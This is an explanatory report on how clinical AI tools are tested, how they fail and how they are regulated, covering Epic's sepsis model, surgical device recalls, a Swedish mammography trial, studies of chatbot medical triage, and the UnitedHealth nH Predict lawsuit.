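The gap arose mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what to predict. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the patient's score rises at 12:15 because antibiotics are among the model's inputs. The score matches the eventual billing code, but the doctor learns nothing from it. Singh's team excluded scores that came too late to be useful. A later study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), used only data from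 before patients had received tests or treatment and found that the model did no better than chance.

The Epic sepsis model was also less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its accuracy could also change within one hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

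Nobody had altered the software. The hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many had COVID-19, which no test in 2018 could have included. This is called drift, when a model stays the same but the patients, or the way staff record their data, no longer match what it learned from. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. They may have been, but a ward with too few nurses cannot respond to all of them.

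Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which was built with a different method and can be adjusted using each hospital's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. The table converts the results to cases per 1,000 stays or visits. For version 2, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm would catch 60% of cases.

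| Version and site | Sepsis cases | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 70 | 23 | 158 | 1 in 8 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 163 | 1 in 8 |
| Version 2, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 112 | 1 in 4 |
| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 58 | 1 in 4 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 18 | 11 | 39 | 1 in 5 |

The two Michigan rows are only roughly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently. The 2026 study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, and the new version cannot reliably score them. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get too many alarms.

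An independent test before 2018 could have found much of what was wrong with version 1, since the Michigan team needed only ordinary hospital records to evaluate it. No government tester had that job, and the FDA was slow to take it on. When the agency listed sepsis alarms as devices in its 2022 guidance, no sepsis product on sale had clearance. Hospitals kept using them, and there is no public sign that the FDA acted against any hospital for doing so. Ordering thousands of wards to switch off their alarms at once would have had its own risks, which is a good reason to check such products before they are widely used.

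### Recalls and a surgical navigation system

FDA review also misses some faults. In August 2025 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study in JAMA Health Forum that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a February 2026 Reuters investigation, reported that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed faults that the review had missed. However, a recall does not necessarily mean that a device is dangerous, since it may involve only a software correction while the device stays in use. The 60 devices are also a small minority of the more than 1,350 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, according to MedBound Times.

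Reuters examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Tuoi Tre News's copy of the investigation. At least ten of the patients involved were injured.

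Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued. Tangermann reports in *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim* that one lawsuit alleges Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when the injuries happened, and that there is no credible evidence that the AI caused them.

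Integra is right about the limits of the reports. Anyone can file one, the FDA does not verify them all, and they do not show how many operations went well. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 1,000 operations a year before the change and 10,000 a year afterwards. Eight reports in three years would be 2.7 per 1,000 operations, and 100 reports in four years would be 2.5, so the rate would have fallen slightly. If the number of operations stayed the same, the rate rose more than ninefold. News coverage and lawsuits can also prompt people to report incidents they would not otherwise have reported. According to Ground News, at least 115 of the 1,401 reports on AI devices that Reuters analysed mentioned a problem with software or an algorithm.

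The reports are still a good reason to investigate. An engineer could place an instrument in a model skull and measure the distance between its real position and the position shown on screen, with the machine learning switched on and off. The maker could have run this laboratory test before releasing the update. Under 510(k), though, companies often present a new AI device as an update of an existing one, a practice that Reuters criticises, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. A reviewer who concentrates on what the two versions share may give too little attention to what has changed.

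### A trial with 106,000 women

AI has done much better in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest.

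*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the final results of a trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

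The researchers mainly wanted to know about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include some that the earlier screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI group did no worse.

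If the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group are the 19.5% that screening did not find, then screening found about 6.4 per 1,000. The same calculation gives about 5.0 in the other group. Screening with AI support therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm, and those women may have had treatment they didn't need. However, epocrates notes that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the invasive, larger and more aggressive kinds, which screening most needs to catch early. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

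A laboratory test could not have produced these results. A developer can run software on 10,000 old scans and count how many known cancers it marks, but if it marks a spot on a scan that radiologists cleared years ago, nobody can call the woman back to check whether the mark was correct. Testing on old scans also can't show how radiologists will respond to the software. One might ignore a correct mark after a morning of false ones, or read a scan less carefully because the software rated it low-risk. The trial's results included the effects of these reactions, and because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, differences in age or health between the groups are unlikely to explain the results.

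The trial answers the question only for one way of using AI in one country's screening programme. In the US, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. Still, neither version of Epic's sepsis model has evidence of this quality. The 2026 validation measured how well the scores predicted sepsis, but its design could not show whether the alarms saved lives.

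### Who can act when a tool fails

A hospital can act fastest, as Michigan did when it switched off its sepsis alerts within weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. It can also change the threshold or silence repeat alarms for the same patient for eight hours, which reduces the number of alarms but does not make any alarm more accurate. To know when to take these steps, it has to track the tool's performance, for example by recording each month the number of alarms, how many of those patients turned out to have sepsis, and how many patients with sepsis set off no alarm. Many hospitals do not make even an initial check of this kind before they start using a sepsis tool. In an editorial accompanying the Michigan study, doctors and researchers in California argued that hospitals should employ data scientists to evaluate models, much as they employ clinicians to adapt national guidelines. A large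 academic hospital can afford this, but a rural one with 25 beds probably cannot, and it would see too few sepsis cases in a month to detect a change in the tool's performance.

Epic, the vendor, can retrain the model and compare hundreds of hospitals, so it is better placed than any one customer to notice if alarms double everywhere in the same week. But a fix helps only the hospitals that install it. In August 2025, three years after Epic released version 2, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

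The FDA can order a recall, warn every hospital at once and require post-market surveillance. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused. This reporting works reasonably well for an instrument that breaks during an operation, but badly for drift. When an alarm fails to sound, the doctor records that the patient had sepsis and has no reason to file a report about the software. To detect such failures, the FDA would need regular performance figures from vendors or hospitals, like the monthly counts above. The duty to report does not apply to software that meets all four conditions in the January guidance. A hospital that wants performance figures for such software has to ask for them in the contract, as a buyer like the NHS can when it buys note-taking tools.

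The FDA is considering what to require of generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that asks for views on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper proposes sorting devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, which resembles the OCC's method for banks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and has not yet proposed rules.

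Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic hospitals build for their own use. He thinks the government should neither regulate these tools as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alarm has the patient data and can retrain the model or switch it off, so it could respond to drift faster than Epic and its customers did. But it would be checking its own work, and the Michigan study was useful largely because its researchers had not built the model.

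## Patients who ask chatbots for medical advice

Someone who describes a headache to a chatbot at home may have nobody to notice a mistake, whereas a nurse may still notice a patient getting worse when a hospital's sepsis alarm fails. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people a week who discuss their health with ChatGPT. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF, in which 41% of people who got health information from AI said a major reason was wanting to consult it before deciding whether to see a doctor. A chatbot that answers them is doing triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care, even if its developer did not intend it to.

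### An experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what care to seek. Their study, led from the University of Oxford, appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

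The researchers then gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two scenarios each. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%.

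The chatbot users did about as well as the control group at choosing what to do, but worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 34.5% of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 48% of the control group's were.

A test of the models alone would have given some warning, since they chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time. But the same test would have made them look almost perfect at identifying medical conditions.

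### Where the right answers went

Correct answers disappeared at two points. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

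The first drop came largely from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest other causes. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

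The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One response correctly recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The second drop was at least as large, and it happened after the model had mentioned a correct condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Participants put 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were right, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article for Gavi, explains that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis.

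Users also cannot rely on how certain a chatbot sounds. One participant in the Oxford study justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence in each answer. In all 23 cases where a chatbot underestimated a psychiatric emergency, it rated its confidence as high.

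### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Exam questions already contain the facts needed to answer them, and they don't test whether a person can understand the answer and act on it.

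The researchers tested the chatbots with simulated patients, which seem closer to real use. They gave each scenario to a second language model, told it to play the patient, and had it consult the chatbot. In 300 of these conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their success at naming conditions in a given scenario did not predict how well people would do in it. Their choices were also oddly uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

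*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of the problem a "preformulation gap", meaning that most tests begin after somebody has put the patient's trouble into clear words. Its researchers wrote four cases that open with vague, misspelled messages and reveal the danger only in later turns, to test whether the model asks the key questions before it gives advice. This is a better test of the first drop in the table, but it can't measure the second because it involves no person who might overlook the advice.

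### Newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, so it tested models that are now old. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had since corrected some of the problems. Newer models do well in tests without users. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that most models matched physicians on basic cases, but that superficial changes in how a patient described the problem could lower their accuracy. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

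However, these results are again for models alone. No experiment like Oxford's appears to have been done with 2026 models, and two reviews published that autumn suggest that the evidence on real users is thin. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that studies of self-diagnosis mostly recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four eligible studies, all of older tools that follow fixed rules.

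The best recent evidence comes from an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits at a hospital in China, where Chen and colleagues randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. It also raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%.

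The chatbot's answers were also more cautious about antibiotics than about tests. It attached warnings to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues connect this to developers' fear of lawsuits, because a developer may be liable for a bad drug recommendation but does not pay for an unnecessary test. Each answer may have been reasonable, and fewer antibiotics may have been good for patients. But the effect was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' suggestions, and no test of the model includes those doctors. Patients with access to the chatbot also reported less intention to follow their doctor's advice.

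### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within seven weeks researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published the first independent evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. They collected 960 responses, and for each one the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

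News reports focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. That was 33 of 64 responses, all about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies, such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, the chatbot underestimated none of them. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it told 65% to see a doctor but sent none to an emergency department.

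OPB reports that OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that real patients leave out symptoms and would probably get worse advice.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health itself. On the four emergency cases, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time in the original format. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those same messages with a single letter.

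Most of the free answers did not fit any of the four lettered options. For suspected ketoacidosis, a typical answer advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or no meter was available. The scoring recorded this as C, "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", and so counted it as an error. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe, and also disagreed that the asthma case needed an emergency department.

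So 52% is not a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in an emergency. But the physician's verdict shouldn't reassure us too much, because advice with several conditions is only safe if patients read all of it and follow the part that applies to them. Many of the Oxford participants lost track of much simpler information.

The scoring dispute does not affect another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings. ChatGPT Health is meant to display a banner with a crisis line when a user may be suicidal. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a message about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, the banner appeared in none, although normal results do not make a suicidal person safer. The banner appeared at all in only four of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. It is a feature of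 the product, so a government tester who examined only the underlying model would not have seen it.

Testing only the dedicated health product would miss health conversations held elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI found that more than 70% of early testers' health conversations took place outside the product, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Launches Health In ChatGPT*, and it later let health information carry over into ordinary chats.

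### Testing with people before release

A developer could have run the Oxford experiment with the same participants a few months before launch and found the same failures. Late testing therefore only partly explains why nobody caught them. The usual tests also leave out the user, so running them earlier would not have helped.

Such a test can be cheap. The Oxford team collected its data in eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff and software. Trials can also follow each participant for longer. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of a well-being chatbot with US college students.

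OpenAI tests health answers before release. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests use realistic conversations, and physicians write the criteria for a good answer, including whether it sends people to urgent care when necessary. These tests can show whether an answer is good (the second row of the table above), but they don't measure what a worried person understands from it.

Testing with people also has limits. The Oxford participants acted out scenarios involving common conditions, without pain or fear. Such tests can also easily miss rare failures, which take post-market surveillance to find. Suppose a chatbot gives disastrous advice in one conversation in 1,000. The Oxford team collected 600 conversations for each model, which would give only a 45% chance of seeing such advice even once. If each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users had one conversation a week, 230,000 of them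 would get disastrous advice every week.

Frequent updates also make testing difficult. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so an eight-week test would have taken up most of the time between them. Testers could run the full experiment for each major new model and a smaller experiment, limited to emergencies and suicide risk, for each update.

Developers can also fix some problems quickly once they know about them. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues added instructions to reason like a frontline clinician, GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy on the 60 cases rose from 74% to 90%. The change took no retraining, but they ran the test only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

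Both research teams want more than voluntary effort. Bean and colleagues urge developers and regulators to test chatbots with human users before using them in healthcare, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest pre-sale safety requirements like those for medical devices. CAISSI's remit does not cover medical advice, so another body would have to impose any requirements.

### Who is responsible for a health chatbot

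In the US, the first candidate is the FDA, whose authority depends mainly on a product's purpose, as it does with hospital software. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But OpenAI also said at launch that it had designed the product to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician" (quoted by Ramaswamy and colleagues). This function is hard to distinguish from triage. The FDA can consider a product's design and marketing as well as its disclaimers, but it has shown little sign of wanting to here. Early in 2026 Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, told Fox Business that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation, according to Gizmodo.

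The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It could act against a company that advertised, without evidence, that its chatbot was as accurate as a doctor, but it does not approve products before sale. The FTC has less to object to if a company makes modest claims and prints a clear disclaimer, even if the chatbot's advice is poor. The FTC can also demand information, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

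States license doctors and therapists, and some now regulate medical chatbots too. Chen and colleagues report that AB 489, a California law of October 2025, forbids AI companies from suggesting that a licensed professional is providing the care and lets the state's licensing boards investigate. Illinois restricted the use of AI for therapy in August 2025. Utah, by contrast, lets AI tools renew some prescriptions. The California law would apply to a chatbot that posed as a doctor, but not to one that described itself as software and misjudged an asthma attack. Several families who believe a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide have sued OpenAI.

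In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software. It too decides what counts as a medical device largely by the maker's intended purpose, so a product sold as a symptom checker must meet its rules, while a general chatbot that makes no medical claims usually falls outside them. OpenAI did not at first offer ChatGPT Health in the UK, the EU or Switzerland, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*. People there could still ask the ordinary version of ChatGPT the same questions.

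Each of these bodies could act on part of the problem, but none is responsible for checking, before a general chatbot is released, whether ordinary people can use its medical advice safely.

### The FDA's meeting on therapy chatbots

The FDA has looked more closely at chatbots for mental health. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss them. Covington (2025) noted growing federal and state government attention to the subject. The chair began by saying that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee instead considered an imaginary product, a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who is not in therapy.

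The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the advisers wanted a health professional to examine the patient first, in case another illness or drug use explains the symptoms, and to agree on a plan in case they get worse. The advisers suggested that the app could have a button that connects the patient to emergency help in one tap. They also said that trials should include patients like those who will use the product and count the cases where it misses a danger, and that the maker should keep collecting similar evidence after release.

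The committee then discussed versions of the chatbot with less supervision, including one that people could buy without a prescription and another that would diagnose depression by itself. Members were more comfortable with these versions for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and wanted long, high-quality trials by independent investigators. They worried about self-harm and about users forming unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. For children, they wanted large trials and versions designed for each age group.

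The last of these imaginary versions, which anyone feeling sad could use without seeing a professional, is much like the general chatbots that millions of people already use this way. A company that seeks the FDA's permission to treat depression may face years of trials, while one that doesn't claim to treat it can offer similar conversations immediately. This gives companies a reason to avoid making medical claims, and so to avoid producing the evidence that a regulator would ask for.

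Few binding measures have followed. The FDA's page on the committee lists no later meeting, and the agency's August 2026 discussion paper has not yet led to any rules. Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* describes the FDA as only beginning to develop a framework for these products.

### When the alternative is no advice

Stricter rules could also deprive people of a useful tool. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because many people have trouble getting care. The FDA's advisers expected therapy chatbots to be especially helpful in rural areas. A study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, cited in *CARE-Bench*, found that questions about personal symptoms and emotional health increased in the evening, when most clinics are closed.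 For someone without insurance who needs advice at night, a chatbot that gets most emergencies right may be better than guessing.

But people without a chatbot can often use a search engine, and the Oxford control group did at least as well that way as the chatbot users did. People who find it hard to search for or read medical information might gain more from a conversation, but the study did not examine them separately. In the Chinese hospital, the patients who accepted the offer of a chatbot were more often young and employed, and all of them already had an appointment. Even so, doctors reported that patients who had used the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly.

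The access argument is strongest for therapy, where waiting lists can be long, and it affects how researchers should design a trial. The FDA's advisers doubted that people on a waiting list make a good comparison group. They know they are getting no treatment, so a chatbot may look effective only because its users feel that someone is attending to them. But for someone who would otherwise go months without help, the waiting list is the realistic alternative to the chatbot. A trial that compared the chatbot with both a waiting list and a human therapist could show whether it is better than nothing and how much worse it is than ordinary care.

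## Insurers that use algorithms to decide which care to pay for

A patient whose doctor has ordered treatment may still go without it if an insurer refuses to pay. Some insurers use software to help judge how much care a patient needs, and it can do harm even when its predictions are accurate on average. Suppose a program predicts that patients with a certain hip fracture will need 20 days in a nursing facility, which is the correct average, though some will go home after 12 days and others will need 30. Errors do little harm if the insurer uses the prediction to plan ahead, for example by ordering a walking frame for day 18. But if the insurer stops paying on day 20, everyone who heals more slowly than average loses coverage while they still need care. A tester who compared the predictions with past records would find no reason to object to either use.

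### How nH Predict works

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before it starts. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay, so an insurer can save a lot by shortening it.

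Since July 2019, UnitedHealth has used naviHealth, a company it bought in 2020, to review these stays. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the insurer, naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay and when they can go home.

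UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the rest of the process. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses nH Predict to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary. At a review, the coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records. UnitedHealth says that only medical directors deny coverage, that they do not rely on nH Predict, and that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation in May 2023.

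Even if all this is correct, nH Predict could affect who loses coverage, because the insurer ends coverage after a review and the tool helps set the review dates. If each review had a 10% chance of ending in a wrongful denial, a patient with two reviews would have a 19% chance of at least one, and a patient with five reviews would have a 41% chance. An early predicted discharge date could therefore lead to more reviews and more denials, even if no physician looks at the prediction. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment.

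Managers' targets probably matter more than the schedule. The health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, one patient could stay longer, but only if others left early. The lawsuit alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. A test of nH Predict would not have included the target.

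### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In May 2022, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin whose estate is the first plaintiff, fell and broke a leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth paid for nursing-facility care from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, writing that more days were "not medically necessary". The physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement. The family appealed, lost, and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until Lokken died a year later.

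Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, won an appeal to an outside reviewer in September 2023, but UnitedHealth had sent a second denial letter the day before, so Kell had to appeal again. The same reviewer rejected that appeal in October, although Kell still could not walk.

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 on behalf of all members in the same position. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore not decide whether nH Predict is accurate or whether Lokken needed more therapy.

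In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve, how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did (*Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs' experts will not be able to test it. But the documents on pay and targets are probably more useful for a claim about who made the decisions.

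On 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The amendment adds a "filed-rate" defence (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). Under that doctrine, courts do not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, so the defence could block the argument that members overpaid for their plans. Georgetown Law's list of filings up to 18 September includes no decision on whether the case can proceed as a class action or whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

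### Counting wrongful denials

In October 2024 the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an investigation of UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for prior authorisation requests rose every year as it automated the process, according to Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024). The Minnesota court, citing the investigation, said the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled since it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

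This timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth acquired naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the figures don't show whether the software was responsible. Later data suggest that denial rates can be high without nH Predict. In June 2024 naviHealth refused 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. UnitedHealth says it does not use the tool for either kind of facility. Both cost more than a skilled nursing facility, for which naviHealth refused 14% of requests.

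The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this on an allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. They make that allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a KFF study of insurance sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act, not Medicare Advantage.

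*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), has better figures on appeals. It covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The table applies both sets of figures to 100,000 denials.

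| | Lawsuit's figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | 18,000 |
| Reversed on appeal | 180 | 17,100 |
| Upheld on appeal | 20 | 900 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | 82,000 |

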